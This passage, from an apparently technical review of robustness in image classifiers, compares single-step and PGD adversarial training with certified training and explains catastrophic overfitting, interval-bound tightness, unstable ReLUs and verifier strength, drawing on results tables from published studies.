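| | 8/255 | 35.00% | 32.45% | 31.20% |

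Training at the larger radius raised certified accuracy in all four cases. Attack accuracy fell in three of them and rose by only 0.18 points in the fourth. In those three cases, anyone comparing the networks by attack accuracy would have chosen the smaller training radius, although the exact results were better at the larger one.

The 6-point rise for the small CIFAR-10 network is far outside sampling error on 10,000 test images, but the 0.7-point rise for the large one is not. Jia and Rinard also trained each network only once. The large network lost 12 points of clean accuracy. The share of its correctly classified images that could be verified rose from 64% to 89%, mostly because it classified fewer images correctly.

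The verifier was exact, so the gap between attack and certified accuracy comes from adversarial examples that the attack missed, not from loose bounds. A binarized unit jumps between 0 and 1, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and PGD has to use an artificial gradient. The gap was largest on MNIST at a certification radius of 0.3. There, the large networks trained at radii of 0.1 and 0.3 had almost equal accuracy under attack (86.98% and 87.90%), but their certified accuracies were 40.14% and 77.59%.

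This weakness of the attack may also explain why training at a larger radius helped at the smaller one. If the attack misses the worst points in a small region, the network stays vulnerable there. Training at a larger radius aims for a positive margin much further out, which may protect some of the nearby points the attack never finds. In the rough formula above, a larger ε also puts more pressure on S.

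The training radius affected the solver's speed too. For the small MNIST network trained at 0.1, the mean solving time rose from 0.0004 seconds at a certification radius of 0.1 to 0.0713 seconds at 0.3. For the version trained at 0.3, the mean time at a certification radius of 0.3 was only 0.0006 seconds.

The effect may be weaker in ordinary ReLU networks, where gradients guide the attack better. The binarized networks also round their inputs. On MNIST they round in steps of 0.61, so a black pixel still rounds to black after any change of up to 0.3. Some of their robustness therefore comes from rounding rather than training.

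For ReLU networks, the closest comparison is the convMedG architecture of Bosman and colleagues, which was more robust on average after PGD training at a radius of 0.3 than at 0.1. The published averages do not show whether the share of inputs verified at a radius of 0.1 went up.

Researchers who design training for certification also often train at a larger radius than the one they certify. To reduce overfitting, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, trained MNIST networks at 0.2 to certify them at 0.1, and at 0.4 to certify them at 0.3. Mao and colleagues also doubled the radius for MNIST at 0.1. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they tuned it between 1 and 1.5 times the certification radius, and elsewhere they kept the two equal. Kaulen and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the ratio along with many other settings, such as the learning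 rate, so their best configurations do not show how much the larger radius contributed.

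## Does single-step training certify as much as PGD training?

On one small MNIST network, single-step training certified as much as PGD training. Wong and colleagues trained the same convolutional architecture twice at a radius of 0.3, once with FGSM from a random start and once with 40-step PGD. They then ran an exact mixed-integer verifier on both networks at a radius of 0.1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy at 0.1 | Certified accuracy at 0.1 | Attack accuracy at 0.3 |
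| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 99.20% | 97.53% | 96.8% | 88.77% |
| PGD | 99.20% | 97.66% | 96.7% | 89.90% |

Both methods used the same training radius, unlike in the MNIST experiments of Bosman and colleagues. A radius of 0.1 is an easy test for networks trained at 0.3, and nearly every image passes, which leaves little room for a difference between the methods. At 0.3, PGD training is ahead by 1.1 points under attack, but the mixed-integer problems at that radius were too large to solve in a reasonable time. Wong and colleagues could not verify networks for any larger dataset for the same reason.

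### When one gradient step is enough

If the loss is linear across the region, a full FGSM step from the original image reaches the exact maximum. It also does if the loss is nonlinear but the derivative for each pixel keeps its sign across the region, because the worst perturbation is still the corner that FGSM picks. The step can miss the maximum when ReLUs turn on or off between the original image and that corner and reverse the signs of some derivatives, as in the two-pixel example above.

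*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* uses gradient alignment to measure how close the loss is to linear. Gradient alignment is the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the region around it. A value of 1 means that the gradient has the same direction at both points, and a value near 0 means that the gradient at the image gives almost no information about the gradient elsewhere. An untrained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, has a gradient alignment of 0.85, so single-step training begins under conditions in which one step works well.

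### How the collapse unfolds

The same study trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with FGSM from a zero start. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Then, within one epoch, the network suffered catastrophic overfitting:

| Measured on test images | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
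| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Anyone who monitored only the training attack would have thought that training was going unusually well.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated the experiment and saved the network many times per epoch. An epoch had about 380 batches, and the collapse went as follows:

1. Over 200 to 300 batches, the direction of the training attack drifted away from that of a PGD attack. The cosine between the two fell from 0.79 to 0.32 before accuracy under PGD dropped.
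2. Accuracy under ten-step PGD then collapsed within about 75 batches. Over one interval of 100 batches, it fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.
3. The single-step attack had by then become harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean images. Even a three-step PGD attack was too weak to reveal the problem, and accuracy under it rose to 86%.

Images with the smallest margins tended to lose their robustness first.

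Training does not repair the damage because, according to Pan, the training loss hardly changes. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to those of the collapsed network. In relative terms, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by about 70% to 77%. The flat loss is weaker evidence than it seems because these runs used heavy label smoothing, which keeps the loss high even when the network is confident and correct.

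Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse. In a tiny network with four filters, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* traced it to a single filter that had turned into an edge detector and amplified fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, but the study could not find such filters in deep networks. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. These accounts may describe the same event at different levels.

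### Step size, radius and training length

Wong and colleagues thought random starts helped because they spread the training perturbations across the whole region instead of only its corners. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* tested this by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner during training. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training only on corners does not lower this accuracy if the search for the corner takes several steps.

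The study's own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. For a step size α between 0 and 2ε, the typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

Applied to the CIFAR-10 networks that Wong and colleagues trained at 8/255, the formula gives:

| Start | Step size | Typical change per pixel | Accuracy under PGD |
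| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 8/255 | 8.0/255 | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 6.5/255 | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 7.1/255 | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 8.0/255 | 0.00% |

Both recipes that moved every pixel by the full 8/255 collapsed. A random start is not necessary. With early stopping, FGSM from a zero start reached 45.35% with a step of 7/255, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. With the full 8/255 step, FGSM from a zero start reached only 36.35%.

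The perturbation radius matters at least as much. In 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, FGSM from a zero start worked up to 6/255, and a random start extended this to 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under attack was 0%. Up to 6/255, all the methods compared, including ten-step PGD, performed almost equally well. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

Training length matters because a short run may end before the collapse. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024), the collapse came about halfway through a 30-epoch run at 8/255, while at 24/255 the network had no robustness left by the third epoch. Stopping early preserves some of the robustness. It raised the accuracy under attack of Wong and colleagues' zero-start network to 38.86%, but cut its clean accuracy by 14 points, to 71.14%.

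### What a collapse means for certified accuracy

Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack, so a network that scores 0.00% under attack at 8/255 also has 0% certified accuracy at that radius, with no need to run a verifier. This result does not determine the same network's certified accuracy at 2/255.

A verifier may still fail on a network that avoids collapse. De Palma and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with a single-step attack that always ends in a corner, the type that collapsed at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, was 74.46%, with little variation across five runs. That is within about two points of the attack accuracy of Mao and colleagues' PGD-trained network, which has the same design but different training settings, and a certified accuracy near zero. The two methods therefore look about equally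 good under attack at 2/255, but De Palma and colleagues did not report a certified accuracy for the single-step network, so whether the methods certify equally well is unknown.

Most research on single-step training also omits the share of inputs that can be certified. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports only accuracy under attack, as does *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which compared more than 20 training methods on the same architectures.

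Training at a larger radius than the one being certified helped Jia and Rinard, but collapse also limits how much larger that radius can be in single-step training. Someone who wants certificates at 2/255 can train at 8/255 or beyond with PGD, but FGSM from a random start is already close to failing at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

### Noise, alignment penalties and averaged weights

*SORA* (2026) sorts the remedies into added randomness, extra penalties in the loss, and step sizes that adapt during training. N-FGSM needs the least computation. It draws its starting noise from a region twice as wide and does not clip the result. It takes no longer than ordinary FGSM training, but it can still fail at large radii. In 160-epoch runs at 16/255, De Palma and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 7.13% under AutoAttack, with a 95% interval of ±11.43 points over five runs, so the outcome depended heavily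 on the random seed.

GradAlign, the remedy that *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* proposes, penalises poor gradient alignment directly. With η a random perturbation within the radius, it adds a multiple of

1 − cos(∇x L(x), ∇x L(x + η))

to the loss. This prevented collapse even at 32/255, and in a run of 200 epochs. But training has to differentiate through the gradient itself, which makes it about three times as slow as FGSM training.

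ELLE, a penalty that takes less compute, uses the fact that a linear function's value at a weighted average of two points is the same weighted average of its values at those points. It takes two random points in the region and a weighted average of them, and penalises departures from this rule. ELLE prevented collapse in every setting that De Palma and colleagues tried, but it was less reliable in Pan and Yao's experiments, where networks trained with it on CIFAR-10 had a mean accuracy under AutoAttack of 32.46% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points.

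Pan keeps the attack unchanged but maintains a running average of the weights, and returns to that average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. Pan's training method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without this safeguard and in none of four with it, although Pan notes that zero collapses in four runs is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The safeguard does not work for ordinary FGSM training, because the average drifts too.

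### Putting a verified bound into the loss

De Palma and colleagues asked whether certified training could also prevent collapse. The interval bound on the worst-case loss stays large if small input changes can grow as they pass through the network. Their main method, Exp-IBP, combines this bound with the loss from a single-step attack:

loss = (attack loss)^(1−α) × (interval loss)^α

Setting α = 0 gives ordinary adversarial training, and α = 1 gives pure interval-bound training. ForwAbs, an alternative that needs less computation, adds a penalty on how wide the intervals could become. It calculates this width by starting with 2ε for every pixel and multiplying by the absolute values of the weights, layer by layer, which takes one extra forward pass.

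The next table shows results for the seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs of 160 epochs. ForwAbs and Exp-IBP both used N-FGSM as their attack. "Certified" counts only inputs proved robust by interval arithmetic, the loosest method, so a stronger verifier might certify more.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Certified, 16/255 |
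| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-FGSM | 77.28% | 37.76% | 0% | 62.38% | 7.13% | 0% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 79.81% | 37.32% | 0% | 64.07% | 18.19% | 0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 77.07% | 40.14% | 0% | 58.44% | 21.13% | 0% |
| ForwAbs | 74.26% | 37.92% | 0% | 46.54% | 17.61% | 0% |
| Exp-IBP | 76.30% | 38.44% | 0% | 31.30% | 20.72% | 20.55% |
| Pure interval-bound | 39.37% | 29.43% | 29.02% | 31.65% | 21.72% | 21.62% |

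At 8/255, N-FGSM did not collapse, and the verified bound made little difference to Exp-IBP's accuracy under attack. De Palma and colleagues had tuned the weight α for accuracy under attack, and the value they chose was too small for intervals to certify any images. At 16/255, Exp-IBP's accuracy under attack was almost three times that of N-FGSM and close to that of ten-step PGD. Intervals certified nearly every image that Exp-IBP still classified correctly under attack. But its clean accuracy was half that of N-FGSM, which is a large loss for a classifier with only ten classes.

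Interval bounds are too loose to certify any inputs for either N-FGSM or PGD, so the zeros for both do not show that they certify equally well. At a radius of 8/255, the interval loss was about 1.9 million for N-FGSM and 1.0 million for ten-step PGD. At 24/255, it was about 3.3 million for N-FGSM and 26,000 for PGD. A proof needs a loss of roughly 2 or less, so all of these losses are far too large, but the trend suggests that PGD training leaves tighter bounds as the radius grows.

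The remedy works less well on harder problems. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, N-FGSM scored 0.02% under AutoAttack at 24/255 on the same seven-layer network. ForwAbs raised this to 4.31%, but ten-step PGD reached 6.15%. On an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network at 24/255, Exp-IBP scored 13.67%, between five-step PGD at 12.39% and ten-step PGD at 15.83%. Depth is a problem for interval bounds. Before training, the interval loss was about 10^16 on the 18-layer network and below 10^6 on the seven-layer one.

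A third variant, which takes a weighted sum of the two losses, appeared more prone to collapse on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, at 12/255, where N-FGSM alone did not collapse. Durand's doctoral thesis, *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (2025), which includes this work, therefore limits the claim to "specific experimental settings".

### What the cheaper training saves

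Pan and Yao timed 100 epochs of each method for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They kept the version of each network with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which hides much of the damage from a late collapse.

| Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, zero start | 37.28% | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 94 |
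| PGD | 44.33% | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 117 |

The single-step methods also used averaged weights, so the last row is the fairer comparison. N-FGSM took just over a quarter as long as PGD training and scored 2.7 points lower. GradAlign lost most of that time saving and scored barely higher than N-FGSM, and on TinyImageNet it took longer than PGD training. The best published single-step methods scored about 50% in 43 to 49 minutes, nearly matching PGD training in well under half the time.

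Wong and colleagues found a larger gap in both time and accuracy. With the same speed-ups for both methods, seven-step PGD training reached 50.69% accuracy under attack in 68.8 minutes, while their best FGSM recipe reached 4.6 points less in 12.2 minutes.

Training time may hardly matter if the aim is to certify a network. Bosman and colleagues used hundreds of hours of computing to verify each of their adversarially trained MNIST networks, whereas faster training saves only an hour or two.

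## Why do the methods leave the same architecture easier or harder to verify?

For a fixed architecture, the time a proof takes depends heavily on the trained weights. A linear classifier is the exception, because its weights determine how robust it is but cannot make the proof harder.

### A linear classifier

With two classes and no ReLUs, the margin is w·x + b. A perturbation δ changes it by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …, and since no δᵢ can exceed ε in size, no term can fall below −ε|wᵢ|. All the terms reach their minimum together when δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ). The worst-case margin is therefore

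w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Take three pixels x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), weights w = (4, −2, 1), b = −1 and a radius of 0.1:

1. The clean margin is 2.4 − 1.0 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.8.
2. The ℓ1 norm is 7, so the formula gives a worst-case margin of 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1.
3. One gradient-sign step moves the pixels to (0.5, 0.6, 0.3), where the margin is 2.0 − 1.2 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.1.
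4. Interval arithmetic takes the lowest value of each pixel with a positive weight and the highest value of the pixel with the negative weight. That is the same sum, 0.1.

The attack and the certificate both give a critical radius of 0.8/7, or about 0.114. Further PGD steps would change nothing, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere. With ten classes, there are nine differences between the true class's logit and the other logits, and one step against each difference finds its minimum.

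A random start slightly weakens FGSM even on a linear model. A step of 1.25ε takes a pixel to the far edge of its range only if the pixel started close enough, so on average the attack reduces the margin by about 86% of the maximum, ε‖w‖₁. Any other difference between FGSM, PGD and a certificate must come from nonlinearity.

The formula also explains why adversarial training favours sparse weights, meaning many are zero. Suppose the third pixel averages only 0.05 brighter than the midpoint in one class and 0.05 darker in the other. A weight of 1 on it adds 0.05 to the average margin but lets an attacker with a radius of 0.1 subtract 0.1. Standard training would use this pixel, but adversarial training does better without it. In an appendix to *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao and colleagues equate this pressure with ℓ1 regularisation,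 a common technique that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. The two differ slightly because the adversarial term sits inside the loss and fades once the worst-case margin is large enough.

### The same function can be easy or hard to prove

In a ReLU network, a proof succeeds when the true worst-case margin is larger than the error in the verifier's bound, and training can change either of them. The two-unit network from the explanation of verifiers shows that the error can change while the margin stays the same. Its margin was 0.3 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −0.7. Because ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) equals ReLU(x) for every x, a network that computes 0.3 + ReLU(x) has the same margin everywhere, and no attack could distinguish the two. But interval arithmetic gives the second network a lower bound of 0.3, which proves it robust.

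The effect of adversarial training on true robustness can be described as "wider margins" only if the margin is a distance in pixel space. Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 against PGD perturbations of 4, 8 and 16 (presumably out of 255). The stronger the perturbations in training, the more closely the score margins on test images clustered around zero. The network became less confident, and more images fell slightly on the wrong side of the boundary.

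These networks were still more robust, because their scores also changed less when the input changed. Wen and colleagues looked at the singular values of each layer's weight matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches its input in different directions. In most layers these were more even after training at 16 than at 4, so a small change could grow unusually fast in fewer directions. In the rough formula for the critical radius, m/S, both the margin m and the total slope S fell, but S fell proportionally more.

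The difficulty of a proof depends on how large the error in the bound is relative to the margin, which in turn depends on how the layers interact. Low scores alone do not make a proof harder, because multiplying the last layer by ten would multiply both the margin and the error by ten.

### How bounds widen through the layers

Suppose a two-layer network without ReLUs has hidden units h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and its output is h₁ + h₂. The x₂ terms cancel, so the output is 2x₁, and a perturbation of radius ε changes it by at most 2ε. Interval arithmetic bounds the change in each hidden unit by 2ε and then adds the two bounds, which gives 4ε.

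Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, call the ratio of the true range to the interval range the propagation tightness, τ. Here it is 0.5. For an output of a linear network with layers W₁ to W_L, it is

τ = (row sum of |W_L ⋯ W₁|) / (row sum of |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|)

The numerator multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative paths can cancel. The denominator takes absolute values first, which prevents this cancellation. For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues fix each unit in the state it has at the original image and apply the same ratio. The result is exact for very small regions, and on a small MNIST network it differed from an exact calculation by 2.2% at a radius of 0.1.

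A tightness of 1 requires all the paths between any given input and output to have the same sign. In a two-layer linear network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero entries in the combined matrix, this condition leaves only 19 of the matrix's 100 signs free to choose. Two random linear layers with 500 hidden units have an expected tightness of only about 0.056. Expected tightness falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the width, and exponentially with depth.

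The effect on certificates follows from the linear formula. If a perturbation can really lower the margin by εS, intervals allow for a drop of εS/τ, so the largest radius they can prove is

τ × m/S

or τ times the critical radius. Making all the weights smaller reduces S but leaves τ unchanged. A training method can therefore make a network far more robust while intervals still certify only the same tiny fraction of its critical radius.

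PGD training appears to do that. Mao and colleagues measured tightness on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. The table includes COLT, a certified training method that does not use interval bounds, with accuracies from earlier work.

| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Clean, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval-bound | 0.803 | 0.977 | 51.3% | 31.0% | 63.0% | 42.2% |
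| COLT | 0.009 | 0.057 | 60.7% | 26.7% | 78.4% | 51.7% |
| PGD | 0.001 | 0.007 | – | – | 81.2% | 69.3% |

At a tightness of 0.001, interval bounds would certify robustness up to about a thousandth of the critical radius. The table has no row for standard training, but Mao and colleagues also varied the PGD training radius from 0.00001 to 0.05 on a three-layer network and found that tightness hardly changed. Training at 0.00001 is practically standard training, so PGD training seems to leave interval bounds about as loose, relative to the truth, as standard training does. They did not test FGSM.

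A more precise verifier may still certify a network whose interval bounds are loose. At 2/255, COLT had about a ninetieth of the tightness of interval-bound training but higher certified accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues compared six certified training methods and found that at small radii the networks with the lowest tightness had the highest certified accuracy. A linear relaxation keeps track of cancellations as long as units are stable, so in the example above it would find the exact range of 2ε. It is inexact only at unstable ReLUs, where each approximation loses some precision and the losses compound from layer to layer, as Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) describe in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*.

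Interval bounds can still weaken verification indirectly if a verifier uses them to decide which units are stable. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), a verifier that did this certified none of 768 images as robust on a PGD-trained network at a radius of 1/500, while one with tighter bounds certified 651.

### Unstable units and local linearity

A network is closer to linear in the region around an image when fewer of its units switch on or off there. This helps attackers as well as verifiers, because the gradient at one point better predicts the network's output across the rest of the region.

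Mao and colleagues estimated the share of switching units in the MNIST networks in *CTBENCH* by adding random noise to each image 50 times and counting the units that changed state. Adversarial training greatly reduced the share compared with standard training, and certified training reduced it further. At a radius of 0.1, interval-bound training left a third as many switching units as EDAC, a refined form of adversarial training. The reduction is evidence that adversarial training makes networks more linear around each image, but the certified accuracy of the adversarially trained networks (PGD and EDAC) was still near zero.

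One possible explanation is that random noise reveals only some of the units that can switch. If a first-layer unit sums 784 pixels with weights of size m, the noise in this test typically moves its input by about 20εm, while the worst perturbation moves it by 784εm. Mao and colleagues found that their estimates came close to the interval upper bound on networks from certified training, but they did not report the same for adversarially trained ones. Another possible explanation is that the verifier relies on computed limits, so a unit that never switches still counts as unstable if its limits are too wide to prove this. Those limits can widen considerably over seven layers.

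*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes adversarially trained networks in general as "not amenable to formal guarantees". This fits the seven-layer convolutional networks but is too broad for the small fully connected ones, where Bosman and colleagues proved robustness at large radii after both FGSM and PGD training.

FGSM and PGD networks may also differ in local linearity. After catastrophic overfitting, the gradient alignment of the CIFAR-10 network described earlier fell from 0.95 to 0.05. A network that is linear across a region has the same gradient everywhere in it, so the collapsed network must have many units that switch and change the gradient. But a network with alignment near 1 can also have many switching units if their effects are small or cancel out, and the verifier may still have to split on each of them. FGSM and PGD networks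 with similar alignment could therefore differ in how hard they are to verify. *CTBENCH* does not include FGSM training, so its counts of switching units cannot show whether they do.

### What sparsity and stability contribute

The best evidence on these causes comes from Xiao and colleagues (2018), who started with an adversarially trained MNIST network with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 units, then changed the training one step at a time. After each step, they ran the same exact verifier, based on mixed-integer programming, at a radius of 0.1. The first row covers 100 images, allowing an hour for each, and the others cover all 10,000 test images, allowing two minutes for each.

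| Training | Clean accuracy | Proved robust | Average solving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| + ℓ1 regularisation | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| + removal of small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 s |
| + removal of rarely switching ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6 s |

The sampling error on the 19% is about 8 points, far too small to matter here. The average time of 2,970 seconds, out of 3,600 allowed, suggests that most of the other queries ran out of time, so the network may well have been robust on nearly all the images. Its accuracy under attack is not given, but the network in the last row scored 95.12% under a 40-step PGD attack.

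Xiao and colleagues attribute the first improvement to sparsity, since fewer non-zero weights mean smaller linear programs for the solver. But ℓ1 regularisation also shrinks the weights that remain. This narrows the limits on each unit and probably makes more units stable, so stability may have contributed as much as sparsity to the jump from 19% to 82%. The next step, setting every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero, isolates sparsity better because it barely changes what the network computes. It added 7 points and halved the solving time.

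The last step targeted the ReLUs directly. If a unit was on for fewer than 10% of the training images, Xiao and colleagues replaced it with zero, and if it was off for fewer than 10%, they removed its ReLU and passed its input straight through. They then went further and added a penalty to the training loss for each unit:

−tanh(1 + u·l)

Here l and u are the lower and upper limits on the unit's input, computed with a form of interval arithmetic. Their product is negative exactly when the unit is unstable. With limits of −2 and 2 the penalty is close to 1, and with limits of 1 and 3 it is close to −1.

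To isolate the effect, they trained MNIST networks that differed only in the weight on this penalty. Compared with no penalty, a strong penalty reduced the number of unstable units by 84%, made verification 65 times as fast, and lowered clean accuracy by 1 point. The next table shows milder penalties, tuned for each dataset and radius. The networks without the penalty include all the earlier steps.

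| Setting | Penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Proved robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | No | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% |
| | Yes | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | No | 97.75% | 91.64% | 77.99% |
| | Yes | 97.33% | 92.05% | 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | No | 64.64% | 51.58% | 45.53% |
| | Yes | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No | 50.69% | 31.28% | 7.09% |
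| | Yes | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty nearly tripled the proved share while accuracy under attack fell by 4.5 points. The network looks slightly less robust, but the verifier could prove much more of the robustness it had. The gap between accuracy under attack and the proved share shrank from 24 points to 6.5. On MNIST at 0.1, accuracy under attack stayed the same and the gap shrank from 3.5 points to 0.8.

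At 2/255 the penalty hardly helped, probably because fewer units can switch in such a small region. At 8/255 it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 10 points, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that a network needs some unstable units to learn a robust classifier for photographs.

Later work has kept the idea. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) proposes a loss based on the slope of the upper line in the ReLU's triangle, s = u/(u − l):

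1 − tanh(2(1 − s)²)

This term falls from 1 when the slope is 1 (a unit that is nearly always on) to about 0.04 when the slope is 0 (a unit that is nearly always off). Minimising it therefore pushes unstable units towards being off, whereas the penalty of Xiao and colleagues treats on and off alike.

### Why adversarial training still led to more time-outs

According to Xiao and colleagues, adversarial training alone makes networks easier to verify because it makes the weights sparser. Bosman and colleagues, however, saw far more time-outs after adversarial training. The findings differ partly because the sparsity is not enough, as the 19% shows. The verification tasks also differed, since Xiao and colleagues used a fixed radius, while Bosman and colleagues searched for the critical radius of each image.

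Their MNIST network nn, for example, had a mean critical radius of about 0.03 after standard training and 0.27 after PGD training. At a fixed radius of 0.1, most queries on the standard version have a counterexample, while most queries on the PGD version are well inside the safe range. A binary search soon moves away from 0.1 and makes most of its queries close to the critical radius, where the worst-case margin is almost zero and even a small error in the bound prevents a quick proof. For the PGD version, the region to verify is also nearly nine times as wide in every pixel, so more units can switch.

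The fixed search grid adds to the number of time-outs. Suppose the verifier fails whenever the radius is within 1% of the critical one. For a critical radius of 0.03, the range where it fails is 0.0006 wide and will usually fall between two grid points, which are 0.002 apart. For a critical radius of 0.27, the range is 0.0054 wide and contains two or three grid points. The second network would cause more time-outs even though the verifier's relative precision is the same on both.

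If larger critical radii fully explained the differences in verification time, time should rise with the radius across training methods. The next table shows both. Each range runs from the mean proved radius to the upper bound on the mean critical radius for the test images, and the times cover training and test images together. DiffAI is a form of certified training, and PGDK is a form of PGD training.

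| Network | Training | Mean critical radius | Hours per query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nn | Standard | 0.031–0.033 | 0.09 |
| | FGSM | 0.174–0.177 | 0.38 |
| | PGD | 0.268–0.271 | 0.34 |
| relu_4_1024 | Standard | 0.073–0.076 | 0.41 |
| | FGSM | 0.223–0.226 | 0.56 |
| | PGD | 0.290–0.293 | 0.42 |
| convSmall | Standard | 0.138–0.150 | 0.22 |
| | DiffAI | 0.149–0.155 | 0.09 |
| | PGDK | 0.159–0.196 | 0.42 |

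The change from standard to FGSM training on nn fits the explanation, since both the radius and the query time rose steeply. Most of the other comparisons don't fit it. PGD training gave larger critical radii than FGSM training on both fully connected networks, but the queries took less time. On relu_4_1024, the average query took about as long after PGD training as after standard training, even though the radius was four times as large. On convSmall, DiffAI and standard training led to similar radii, but queries took less than half as long after DiffAI. They took almost twice as long after PGDK as after standard training, although PGDK's true critical radii may also have been larger.

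*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* found the same advantage for DiffAI on a larger scale. Its verifier was orders of magnitude faster on networks from certified training than on standard or PGD-trained ones, although the paper tested the networks from certified training at larger radii.

Larger critical radii therefore explain some of the extra time-outs, and the weights must account for much of the rest. DiffAI networks are probably easier to verify because DiffAI trains them to have tight bounds. The difference between FGSM and PGD is harder to interpret because the PGD versions of the two fully connected networks misclassified about a fifth of the test images, so the search may have skipped some of the hardest ones. Those versions were also trained at a radius of 0.3 instead of 0.2, which constrains the weights more. To test whether FGSM training leaves the verifier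 more cases to split, one could count the unstable units in both versions at the same radius, on images that both classify correctly.

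## How much of a low verified share is due to the verifier?

If two verifiers check the same network on the same images and one proves far more of them robust, the difference comes from the verifiers. Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack, so the gap between them is the most a better verifier could add. For a network with 50% accuracy under attack and 49% certified accuracy, that is one percentage point.

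In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) showed how large the verifier's effect can be. They compared linear and semidefinite relaxations on networks trained without verification in mind. The smaller architecture, CNN-A, has two convolutional layers, a hidden layer of 100 units and about 200,000 weights. CNN-B has the same layout but about 2 million weights.

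### From linear to semidefinite bounds

Before Dathathri and colleagues' work, semidefinite verifiers had worked only on small fully connected networks. For a network with 10,000 activations, a standard solver would need roughly 10 petabytes of memory. Their solver multiplies the large matrix by vectors without ever storing it, and each multiplication takes about as much work as a forward and a backward pass through the network. The bound is valid after every step, so the solver can stop early.

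In the table, "mixed" training weights the losses on clean images and PGD perturbations equally. The last two columns are certified accuracies.

| Network and training | Radius | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Linear | Semidefinite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST CNN-A, PGD | 0.1 | 99.1% | 95.2% | 0.4% | 87.8% |
| MNIST CNN-A, PGD | 0.3 | 98.6% | 80.0% | 0.2% | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, mixed | 2/255 | 74.2% | 53.0% | 5.8% | 39.6% |
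| CIFAR-10 CNN-B, PGD | 2/255 | 80.3% | 64.0% | 2.2% | 32.8% |
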